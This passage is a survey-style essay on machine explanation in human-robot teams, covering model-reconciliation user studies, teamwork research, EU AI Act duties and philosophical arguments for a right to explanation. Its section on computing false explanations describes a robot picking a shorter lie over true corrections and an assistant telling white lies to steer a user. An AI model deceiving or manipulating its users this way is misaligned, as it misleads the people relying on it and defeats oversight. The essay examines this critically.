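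### Tests in a search-and-rescue game

The first tests of these algorithms with people used maps of a damaged building. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title as the original paper, reports two studies. In the first, 22 people played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map with the plan on it next to a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal.

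The 12 participants who received only these instructions mostly marked every difference. The researchers asked the other ten to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimal and complete. So people can produce such explanations when asked to be brief, but they don't seem to by default, at least on small maps with no time limit. In both groups, more people considered map corrections necessary than sufficient. Some participants added a comparison of costs, and some left out corrections that a teammate could infer from seeing the robot get through.

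In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building. They saw the robot's plan on an outdated map and had to judge whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. For the robot's optimal plans, the explanation was randomly chosen from a full list of differences, a plan patch and a minimal complete explanation. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

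The study had no group that judged the plans without access to explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations improved participants' judgement. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret. Every plan the robot proposed was workable, so participants had no chance to trust it too much, and the increase could reflect either calibrated trust or a generally good impression of the robot.

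The figures on conforming are more informative. The robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. These averages come from partly different maps, but conforming clearly raised plan costs here.

People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a plan. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked much more readily than the other, so a single value of α probably wouldn't suit everyone.

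### Explaining in pieces during the task

A complete explanation may be too much to take in at once. Zakershahrak and colleagues therefore split it into parts and gave each part during the task, shortly before the steps it helped explain. But corrections interact, as in the route example, so a badly chosen part can make an earlier step look wrong. Of their three algorithms for handling this, the strictest keeps every step so far consistent with what the person would expect, while another considers only the steps that come next.

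The researchers recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover, 30 for each of five versions of the explanation. The introduction participants received left out several facts, for example that the rover had limited storage and had to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants marked each of the rover's 30 actions as questionable or not, while also solving spatial puzzles that kept them busy. Two of the actions were random ones the researchers had inserted.

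After excluding invalid responses, the researchers had 94 participants. The three groups that received explanations in planned parts judged between 85% and 87% of the actions correctly. The group that received everything at the start scored 80%, and a group that received the same corrections in randomly divided parts scored 75%. Smaller portions alone therefore don't explain the benefit, and splitting an explanation at random seems to be worse than not splitting it. The groups that received planned explanations also reported a lower overall workload on a standard questionnaire.

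This is the best evidence here that explanations of this kind affect understanding, because participants had to judge particular actions. But the study excluded responses that failed to identify the two random actions, so the remaining data mostly show that people stopped suspecting actions that were fine. Participants who got the explanation in planned parts marked about five actions as questionable, while those who got it all at once marked about seven. The data can't show whether the explanations helped anyone catch a real error, which a handler needs at least as much. The supervisors also had no tasks of their own that the rover depended on.

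### What a model of the listener adds

All of these algorithms rely on a model of the person, so it would be useful to know how much that model contributes. *CX-ToM*, the image-recognition work, includes a comparison, though not on a team task. In a separate experiment from the game with blurred photographs, Akula and colleagues compared eleven conditions, using 150 people with no background in the field and 60 who had trained image classifiers. Each condition had 12 non-experts or five experts.

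Participants first saw 25 images with the machine's answers, and most groups also saw explanations. The new type of explanation named the feature changes needed for the machine to choose another category, such as adding wool and removing the horns and beard to turn a goat into a sheep. In one group, a learned model of the listener selected which pair of categories to compare. Everyone then predicted the machine's answers for eight new images.

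Non-experts who saw no explanations scored 21.4% on justified trust, the prediction measure from the photograph game. Those who saw the new explanations scored 69.1% without the model of the listener and 72.1% with it. Experts scored 28.1%, 70.5% and 74.5% in the same three conditions. In smaller tests on two other image classifiers, the model of the listener added 1 to 4 points.

So most of the gain came from the type of explanation, and modelling the listener added only a little. The participants had all started with much the same gaps in their knowledge of the machine, so a sensible default explanation suited nearly everyone. The result may not carry over to a collapsed building, where a handler and a medic may hold quite different false beliefs about the same corridor.

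### Finding out what the person believes

Model reconciliation in its original form assumes that the robot knows H. In the experiments it did, because the researchers had handed out the outdated maps or left facts out of the introduction. In the field, if the robot's estimate of H is wrong, even a correctly computed explanation can fail. Suppose the handler believes that B takes 24 minutes, but the robot thinks she believes it takes 16. After the corrections about A and C, she believes that A, B and C take 22, 24 and 19 minutes, so she expects C. The robot thinks she now expects B, so it has no reason to think that its explanation failed.

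Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, tried to infer players' false beliefs from their behaviour. Teams of three people searched a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft and could leave numbered markers at the doors. For two players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victims here". The third player's legend had these two meanings swapped, but the player did not know this. A program observed which victims came into each player's view and which markers each player placed, and estimated who had the swapped legend.

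The program was right 65% of the time in 52 missions, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions its accuracy fell to 41%, while human observers scored 33%, a difference of only about one mission. Its task was also much easier because it was given both legends and the fact that exactly one player had a different one. It did poorly when players hardly used the markers or invented their own meaning for one, such as marking rooms full of rubble. It didn't use the players' conversation, which might have helped considerably.

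It may be easier to start from the person's question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats that question as an added constraint on the planning problem. If the handler asks why the robot isn't taking A, the planner can look for the best plan that takes A and report that it needs 22 minutes. The robot doesn't need to know that she believed A took 10 minutes, but this only works if she asks.

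*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a question, which a language model interprets. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, the language model searches the robot's records for the mismatch. Cups may be missing from the robot's records, the robot may not have detected this one, or a precondition for grasping it may not be met yet. The user can then contradict the explanation ("But the microwave is open!"), and the robot changes its model.

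The original algorithm lacks this last step, since its corrections always move the person's beliefs towards the robot's. That could have been harmful at the glass-walled office. In a classical planning model, anything not listed as true counts as false, so in the robot's model, there is no man in the office. A robot that knew what the handler believed might have "corrected" her into thinking the room was empty.

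Besch and colleagues have not yet tested their system with users. They demonstrated it themselves on the real robot, then ran 40 prepared episodes three times each on a simulated copy. The system explained missing objects correctly every time and missing preconditions in 79% of cases. About 78% of its suggestions for getting a better view of an object were right. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was stored under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on missing preconditions to 92%.

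One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers. Their grades agreed closely, but the model was the same small one that had produced the answers. The results show that the system can often find the mismatch, but not whether users find its explanations useful or get more done with the arm. The researchers propose a user study to test that.

### People who don't plan optimally

The method also assumes that the person reasons as well as the planner. Once the handler has the right times for three routes, she will see that B is the shortest. But with a plan of thirty steps, she might accept every correction and still not see that the plan is best. The explanation would still count as complete under the formula, because an ideal planner with her corrected beliefs would agree with the robot.

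Most work in the area assumes that observers are perfectly rational. Chakraborti and colleagues call these observers "(super-)humans" and found surprisingly little research on observers with limited reasoning. Learning from people's reactions to a robot's plans may capture some of their limits indirectly, but Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will fit a particular person. A simple remedy is to state the conclusion as well as the corrections: "A takes 22 minutes and C takes 19, so B is quickest at 16." Some participants in the map study added such comparisons unprompted.

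### Computing a false explanation

The algorithm only considers corrections that agree with the robot's model. Its designers imposed this rule separately from the requirement that the plan be optimal in H + E. Chakraborti and Kambhampati pointed out in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) that without the rule, a robot could explain its plan with claims that contradict its own model, and that these might be shorter or easier to follow than the truth.

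In the route example, the shortest true explanation needs two corrections, but the robot could satisfy the handler with one false statement, that B takes 9 minutes. B would then beat A at 10 and C at 14. An algorithm that searches for the shortest explanation and has no rule about truth would select the lie. The handler might discover it when the robot arrived 7 minutes late, but only if she connected the delay with the explanation.

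In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's scenario, several piles of rubble after an earthquake force a rescuer to take a roundabout route. An honest explanation has to include all of them, but the false claim that one door is blocked would be enough to explain the route. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a gentler case in which a personal assistant tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily. Kambhampati told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) that "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it".

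The user studies couldn't have detected such lies, because they recorded whether people recognised a plan as optimal, found its steps unobjectionable or felt satisfied. A well-chosen falsehood could produce all of these results as well as a true explanation could. This matters most for the philosophical argument, which requires faithful explanations.

An engineer can check for lies by comparing each correction with the robot's model, if the robot records both. Omissions are harder to judge, because every minimal explanation deliberately leaves some false beliefs uncorrected. When the handler was only wondering about the robot's route, it was right to leave out the charger's location. But if she then sends a second robot to recharge at the wrong end of the building, she needed to know where the charger was.

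## The sociotechnical argument: teamwork, organisations and the law

The charger's location mattered to the handler only once she had a second robot to recharge. The sociotechnical argument starts from dependencies like this one. It then claims that explanations help teammates anticipate each other better than training or a simpler machine would, which is doubtful.

### What joint activity requires

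*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes two people driving home from a party. Bob doesn't know the way, so he plans to follow Alice, who is going somewhere near his home. If Alice doesn't know he is behind her, she may drive too fast for him to keep up. If a friend arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide she is lost, and drive off on his own. Alice then circles back to look for him. She could have kept the convoy together by explaining the side streets, but so would a direct agreement before they left, which Klein and colleagues recommend.

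They consider work joint when the parties intend to work together and each party's actions depend on the other's. Two researchers who each write half a paper and combine the halves at the end are working in parallel, and they barely need to predict each other. A robot that searches the east wing alone while firefighters search the west wing is in much the same position, so it has little to explain until its work affects theirs.

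Kong and colleagues took their four commitments from this line of work, which describes each of them more fully:

- The agreement to work together is usually tacit. It obliges each party to repair misunderstandings when it detects them, and to warn the others before dropping out.
- Predictability covers how long an action will take and how difficult it is, as well as what comes next.
- Being ready to take direction means that others can change what a party is doing when conditions or priorities change.
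- The parties keep testing and repairing their common ground as they work, and it allows them to be brief. A relay runner only has to say "stick" for the next runner to reach back for the baton.

Explanation is one way of meeting these requirements, though it isn't on the list itself, and sometimes a signal without a reason is enough. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) mention drivers who turn on their emergency lights while rushing someone to hospital. Other drivers learn that the car has stopped following the usual rules, and they can keep clear without knowing why.

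In other cases, part of the problem is that people don't know the system's reasons. According to the same article, the most automated systems in airliners often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues want machines to make their targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions obvious. A good display could show nearly all of these, but it would only partly explain why the automation was acting as it was.

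### Working out what a task needs

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a method for designing robots that work with people. The method requires that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge (observability), rely on the other's actions when planning its own (predictability), and influence what the other does (directability). For each step of a task, the designer asks who can do it, who could help, and what the parties must be able to see, predict and influence for the help to work. A dependency is required if one party can't do the step alone, and optional if help only makes the work faster or more reliable.

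Suppose the robot with the medical kit has to pass through a closed fire door that it can't open. A firefighter has to open it, and he needs to know that the robot is coming and when it will arrive, and to have a way to make it wait. He can help without knowing the reasons for the robot's actions.

The glass-walled office involves an optional dependency. The robot can search offices without the handler, but it would find more people if she told it what she could see. She has no reason to tell it unless she knows that it has detected nobody and that its heat camera can't see through glass. This time the robot has to make observable both its result and the explanation for it. A designer who worked through the search in this way could identify the few explanations the team needs before anyone had to rely on them.

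### Shared knowledge and divided knowledge

Research on human teams provides the second step of the sociotechnical argument, which is that people anticipate each other better when they understand their task in similar ways. Sharolyn Converse, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas introduced the concept of shared mental models in the early 1990s to study team training. According to the 2022 review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, human teams that establish and maintain a shared mental model are more effective.

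The overlap doesn't have to be very accurate. Mental models are simplifications with large gaps. The review repeats an observation by the design researcher Donald Norman that people press the clear button on a calculator many more times than necessary, and they can still use the calculator even though their mental model of it is wrong.

There is less evidence about teams that include machines. The review found that researchers lack consistent terms and effective measures for shared models between people and AI systems. Even one person's model is hard to measure, because researchers can capture only what they think to ask about, and their questions may change the model. For example, asking a handler how far she trusts the robot's heat camera may make her start to doubt it.

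The psychologist Daniel Wegner described a different arrangement in the 1980s and called it transactive memory. The members of a group remember different things and know whom to ask, so they don't each have to learn what the others know. In a couple, for example, one partner may keep track of birthdays and the other of car repairs.

The difference affects how much a machine should explain, and to whom. In the collapsed building, a medic knows about injuries, a structural engineer knows which ceilings will hold, and the handler knows the robot. If good teamwork required everyone to have the same picture, the robot would have to explain its detour to all of them. If the team works by dividing its knowledge, the robot can explain the detour to the handler, and the medic only needs to hear that the kit will be six minutes late. Everyone should still know what the robot can and can't find out,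 just as everyone knows to ask the engineer about ceilings. Someone who knows that its heat camera doesn't work through glass won't rely on it to clear a glass-walled office.

Real teams share some knowledge and divide the rest. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) describe a shared mental model as the partners' shared knowledge of each other's roles, which leaves each free to specialise. They also cite Nancy Cooke, who studies team cognition, for the view that efficient teamwork depends more on effective interaction than on a large store of shared knowledge. Members have to know when to pass on information and when to ask for it. But a strict division of knowledge is risky in an emergency. If the handler gets hurt, somebody else must understand the robot well enough to take over, so a second person should probably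 receive its more important explanations too.

### The agent transparency model

Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed a model in 2014 of what a machine should convey to its human partner. They called it the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Its three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). A drone over the collapsed building might send these messages:

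| Level | What the machine conveys | Message from the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, aims, plans and actions | "I am flying to the north stairwell to look for survivors." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it has considered | "I am going round the east side because there is thick smoke on the west side." |
| 3 | The outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are | "I should arrive in four minutes with a third of my battery left. There is about a one in five chance that smoke will turn me back." |

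In a person, each part of situation awareness builds on the one before, but the levels of the model are independent, so the drone could send its forecast without its reasoning. Only the level 2 message explains a choice. A medic waiting for pictures from the stairwell can plan around the four minutes without knowing why the drone chose the east side.

Reasons can also help the handler change the drone's decision, while a forecast helps her plan around it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an agent that tells its operator which three constraints its plan is based on. The operator may have information that the agent lacks, such as intelligence reports, and may tell it to ignore one of the constraints. In the same way, if the smoke on the west side cleared five minutes ago, the handler can correct the drone, but only if she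 knows that smoke was the reason for its route. This seems to me the best argument for giving teammates reasons as well as forecasts.

The 2018 paper extends the model so that information also flows from the person to the machine. Each shares its goals, reasoning and expectations, and both keep track of who is responsible for what, but the person has the final say. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as the job becomes more urgent. The person can tell the agent to give more weight to timeliness, then look at its new plan. Alternatively, the person can suggest sending an aircraft and let the agent assess that option.

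Experiments have mostly found it better to show people more of the levels. Barnes and colleagues note that these experiments measured separate decisions, each "a frozen slice of time", whereas in a rescue each decision changes the next.

### Displays and explanations under time pressure

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on research for the US military, divides transparency into two components. Display transparency gives people a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability provides information, usually afterwards, about the logic or reasons behind what it did or recommended.

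The committee expects people under time pressure to base their decisions mainly on the display. Explanations would mainly improve their mental models, which would help them next time. When people have time to read and think, both the display and the explanations could affect the decision directly. In the collapsed building, the handler would work from a map showing the robot's path and the areas its heat camera can't check, and would learn at the debriefing why the robot drove away from the man in the office.

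The report presents this as the committee's opinion and calls for research on when each kind of information helps. It also mentions researchers who think soldiers will be too busy even for real-time displays and would instead give them the information in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards.

The boundary between the two components is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Some of the committee's evidence for display transparency comes from experiments on Chen's model, in which the display included the agent's reasoning. "Thick smoke on the west side" is a reason, and the handler can read it in a second or two. She can't absorb a long explanation in the middle of a search, but the committee's warning about high workload is about "extensive" explanations, so a short reason on the display may be compatible with its advice.

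### People outside the team

The word "sociotechnical" goes back to a 1951 study of British coal mines by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute. New machinery had broken up small groups of miners who used to do the whole job together, and managers had divided the work among shifts that each did one part. Coordination between the shifts suffered. Later designers concluded that they should plan the machines and the working arrangements together. So a fire service that buys a search robot should also decide who watches the screen, who may redirect the robot and who reads its logs.

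This brings in people who never work with the robot. Suppose that medics reach the man in the glass-walled office twenty minutes late because the robot didn't mark his position. Several people may then have questions:

| Person | Question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did the heat camera fail, or was it the glass? | Sensor logs and the software version |
| Manager in the fire service | Do handlers need different training? | A comparison with other searches |
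| Bystander, here the man himself | Has it noticed me, and is anyone coming? | A spoken message at the time |
| Investor in the manufacturer | How often does this happen, and who pays? | Incident rates and legal claims |
| Regulator | Could the handler have noticed and stepped in? | A secure record of what the robot detected and the handler saw |

No single explanation could serve all of them. The man needs a few words within seconds. The regulator can wait months but needs an unaltered record. The investor hardly needs to know why the robot drove away on this occasion.

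Some useful explanations come from other people. In 2021, Upol Ehsan and colleagues proposed that AI systems should show who has used them, what those people did with the output, when and why, which they called social transparency. They interviewed 29 people about an imagined system that recommends prices to salespeople and shows how colleagues responded to its earlier recommendations. A handler with a similar record might see that two colleagues had ignored the robot's "nobody here" reports beside windows, and that one of them had noted "can't see through glass". The robot's own software may not be able to report this limitation. But interviews about an imagined system can't show that such a record helps people make better decisions, and the record could also spread a colleague's mistake.

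Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton (2024), in *Mediating Explainer for Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that a separate AI system do the explaining. They draw on the economic problem of delegating a task to someone whose work is hard to check. They argue that no person could follow all the reasoning of several highly autonomous machines in real time. The mediating explainer would gather information from the machines, adapt it to the handler's workload, and give managers, auditors and the public the information they need. Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton also think the explainer could report more openly than people do, because it would not fear punishment.

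That last advantage is doubtful, because the company that configures the mediator may worry about lawsuits even if the mediator itself has nothing to fear. The mediator also depends on what the robot's software makes available, and every retelling can introduce errors. Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton acknowledge that people may not trust the mediator either, and that the case for it grows only as machines become more autonomous and more varied. Their proposal is purely conceptual, and they call for simulations and case studies. One handler working with one robot would probably not need a mediator.

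### What rules and standards require

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of these rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Four articles bear on explanation:

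| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Provider of a high-risk system | Enable deployers to interpret the output, and supply instructions | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, through the design | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, override it and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
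| 50, transparency to the public | Mainly providers | Among other things, make sure people know when they are interacting with AI | Mostly August 2026 |
| 86, right to explanation | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Formally August 2026 |

Article 86 helps people seriously affected by a decision. The Act's list includes, for example, systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services. If such a system ranked two collapsed buildings and the fire service sent its first crew to one of them, a survivor from the other could probably ask the service for an explanation. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, the right doesn't cover safety components in road traffic or in water, gas, heating and electricity supply.

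Article 86 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, since the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list it among the exceptions to that general date. But the right covers only listed high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to those systems until December 2027. People may have little use for the right before then.

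The search robot itself is presumably machinery, which the amendment treats separately. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the Act's own high-risk regime no longer covers AI in machinery products. Machinery rules that reflect the Act's requirements are due to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the army robots in much of the research on human-autonomy teams.

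Voluntary standards cover explanations in more detail. IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, rates transparency from level 0 to level 5, separately for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, documentation and interactive training satisfy the lower levels. At level 3, the system can answer when a user asks why it just did something, and at level 4 it can also say what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the highest, it explains itself continuously without being asked and adapts its explanations to the user. The standard leaves others to decide which level a particular robot should reach.

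The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles in the same year. First, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Second, its audience should be able to understand them. Third, the evidence or reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. Fourth, the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. The third principle is the faithfulness requirement. The fourth would apply at the glass wall, where the robot had no basis for treating the office as empty.

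None of these texts requires a machine to explain itself to a teammate without being asked. Article 14 is the closest legal provision, because it is meant for people who supervise a system, as a handler supervises a robot. It requires that the handler be able to understand and stop the system, and part of that understanding can come from the handler's training.

### Predictability without explanation

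Klein and colleagues observe that members of skilled teams become predictable to each other by working together for a long time. Organisations with high staff turnover can't rely on this, so they use fixed procedures instead. Training together also helps. In an experiment that Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote published in 1995, groups of three learned to assemble a radio, either together or individually. The groups that had trained together later remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors, apparently because they had learned who was good at what.

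A procedure could even have replaced the missing explanation at the glass-walled office. Suppose the robot always marks a casualty on the map within ten seconds of detecting one, and the handler knows this. When the robot stops beside the office and no mark appears, she can infer that it hasn't detected the man. She can then send the medics herself without knowing about the cabinet or the heat camera.

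Simple design is another alternative. Klein and colleagues note that people quickly hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings are easy to see, but hesitate to do so with complex agents. Making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable, and its operators may then be reluctant to adapt to it.

For routine work, these alternatives probably work better than explanation, because the team prepares them in advance and they don't take the handler's attention during a search. They work less well when something happens that nobody trained for, or when a medic joins halfway through. They also don't show the handler which of the robot's assumptions she should correct. In the smoke example, years of experience with the drone might let her predict that it would fly round the east side, but she would still need to know that it was relying on an old smoke reading.

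Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that AI agents built on language models can behave differently from one session to the next, because a developer has updated the model, changed its instructions or given it new tools, or because the agent has stored new memories. What people learned about an agent during their own training may no longer hold. The National Academies' committee raised a similar concern about learning systems, and suggested research on how to convey quickly when and how a system's behaviour has changed.

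This strengthens the case for explanation less than one might expect, because Lou and colleagues also warn that such agents produce fluent explanations whose basis in evidence is hard to establish. A team that can't rely on its training may not be able to rely on the agent's explanations either. Their paper is a commentary that sets out a research agenda, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

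The third step of the sociotechnical argument therefore holds only under some conditions. A handler who has run forty searches with the same robot doesn't need to hear why it slows down at doorways. If an update stops it from slowing down, someone should tell her before the next search, but either the manufacturer or the robot could do this.

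## The philosophical argument: when reasons are owed, and when they are owed unasked

If nobody tells the handler about the software update, her next search will probably go worse. According to the philosophical argument, somebody has also failed her, even if the search goes well. The argument has to show that she is owed reasons, and then that she is owed them even if she doesn't ask. It began with the survey by Atakishiyev and colleagues, which supplied only a remark about the causal history of actions.

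### What an explanation contains

David Lewis held in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which includes its causes, their causes, and how they are connected. In his example, a car crashes because the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, and another car was coming round a blind corner. Each of these has its own causes, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless. Nobody could know the whole history, so every real explanation gives only part of it. Someone who blames the tyre and someone who blames the drink may agree completely about what happened but be interested in different parts of it.

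An explanation can also work by ruling out a cause. If a CIA agent was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" partly explains why he was there, because it rules out a plot. By this standard, "it wasn't a fault" partly explains why the robot left its route.

Lewis also lists ways explaining can go badly. For example, the listener may already know the information, want to know something else, get more than she can handle, or keep a false belief that the explainer should have corrected. The message about the fallen cabinet left the handler with a false belief of this kind. But Lewis points out that none of these failings is special to explanation, since someone describing Melbourne's rail and tram network can go wrong in the same ways.

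A description of the trams can be accurate and useful even if nobody has a right to it, and the same is true of a causal history. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that philosophers of explanation have been reluctant to draw on psychology. But even a definition that took full account of the listener would only describe good explanations, and we would still need a moral premise to conclude that the handler should get one.

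Lewis's account also doesn't fit the future strategies that Kong and colleagues want systems to disclose, because an action that hasn't happened yet has no causal history. "I will search the side room next" is useful to the handler, but it announces an action without explaining it.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

One candidate for the moral premise concerns responsibility. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who uses a program to rank job applicants. The program recommends against April because she is a Black woman, and Herbert rejects her. He reasonably believes that the program isn't biased, because an organisation he has good reason to trust has accredited it.

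Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert isn't to blame for discriminating against April. A person is morally responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. He could know this if he had the program's reasons. Even if the program relied on her college, hobbies and postcode instead of her race, he might recognise the college as a historically Black one and become suspicious.

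Baum and colleagues argue that it is hard to blame the developers instead, because so many people contribute to such a system that it is difficult to single anyone out, and because the developers may have done their best and been unable to foresee this result. They want somebody to be answerable, partly because people who can be blamed have an incentive to be careful. They also think that April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, was harmed by a system that people set up and used, so she should be able to demand an apology from one of them.

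Baum and colleagues add a second argument, about disagreement. Suppose Herbert would have put April in his top three and the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have used evidence that people with her qualifications soon move on to better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. If the recommendation matches his own judgment, it changes nothing. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation either is pointless or undermines the responsibility of the person who receives it.

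This dilemma is too simple. Agreement from an independent source is a reason to be more confident. Herbert could also look up past disagreements, and if the program had usually been right, following it wouldn't be arbitrary. But he couldn't tell from a good track record whether he was discriminating against April, so the first argument still holds.

The handler can be in Herbert's position. Suppose the robot's video is down, and it recommends ending the search of an office because it has detected nobody there. She approves without knowing what she is approving, because the robot hasn't told her that it looked through a glass wall with its heat camera. If it had, she could have worked out that nobody had really searched the office.

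The explanation has to include even mistaken reasons if the system relied on them, and it should state what role each reason played. In another version of the story, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. If Herbert learns only that the program would have recommended April without the bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe counted against her or merely kept her degree from counting in her favor.

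Researchers disagree about whether software has reasons in the required sense. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that explanations in terms of reasons are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems. But Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its reasons. Baum and colleagues need only a modest version of this view, in which a reason is any information that helped to determine the output.

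This argument mostly serves April, or the person in the office, who needs somebody to be answerable. The handler can also complain that it is unfair to make her answer for approvals while withholding what she needs to judge them. That premise is hard to reject, but it applies only where she makes the decision. She doesn't answer for a turn that the robot made by itself and that nobody expected her to approve. Baum and colleagues also accept that in some very fast decisions, such as those of certain self-driving cars, it may be better to have nobody directly responsible than to wait for an explained handover.

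Their argument does support giving some reasons unasked. They would present the most relevant reasons together with the recommendation, and the rest on request.

### A right to explanation

April needs somebody to answer to her. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead from what people need to stand up for themselves. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. A right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

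People have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex proprietary model to evaluate its teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. So they couldn't tell what they should have done differently or whether they had grounds to appeal.

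Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of a mistake is not enough. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint, but most people wouldn't have known what to make of the score without knowing why the employers thought the test was relevant.

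Vredenburgh argues that the right to explanation applies only to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. It covers only general rules, why they are appropriate, and what people can do to meet them. Institutions don't usually have to give the actual motives behind each decision, and tailoring explanations to each person would cost too much. General rules can still expose mistakes. The algorithm that the Australian government used to look for welfare fraud assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who wrongly received a debt notice can see why once they learn about this assumption.

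So a survivor could use this right to ask how the fire service decides which building to search first. The handler could use it to learn that the robot puts possible casualties before its route, but not why it turned into a side room this morning. The service would have to tell her the rule before the search, since she can only plan around it if she already knows it. The right therefore requires the service to disclose some things unasked, but it can do so in training.

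*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that there is no general right to an explanation, even in institutions, because the most plausible versions of that right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what matters. Karlan and Kugelberg grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Such cases may be less rare in a team, where the handler works with the robot for hours and can compare its reasons with what she sees. Her claim to an explanation could also rest on her role in the team, even if people in general have no such right.

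Another possible premise is Grant, Behrends and Basl's argument, in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. This would support giving reasons to April and the survivor, but not usually to the handler, because the robot usually isn't making decisions about the handler.

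### Acting on someone's behalf

The handler, or her service, gave the robot its task. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, discuss agents that people send off to do a job with little supervision. One of their examples is a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal for another one, after which its commander asks for a justification. They want such an agent to be able to:

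- explain its planning decisions, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each;
- report what it did, in as much detail as the person wants;
- explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted;
- put all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

The agent therefore needs to remember what it considered at the time. Langley and colleagues focus mainly on the debriefing afterwards, when a supervisor can question the agent.

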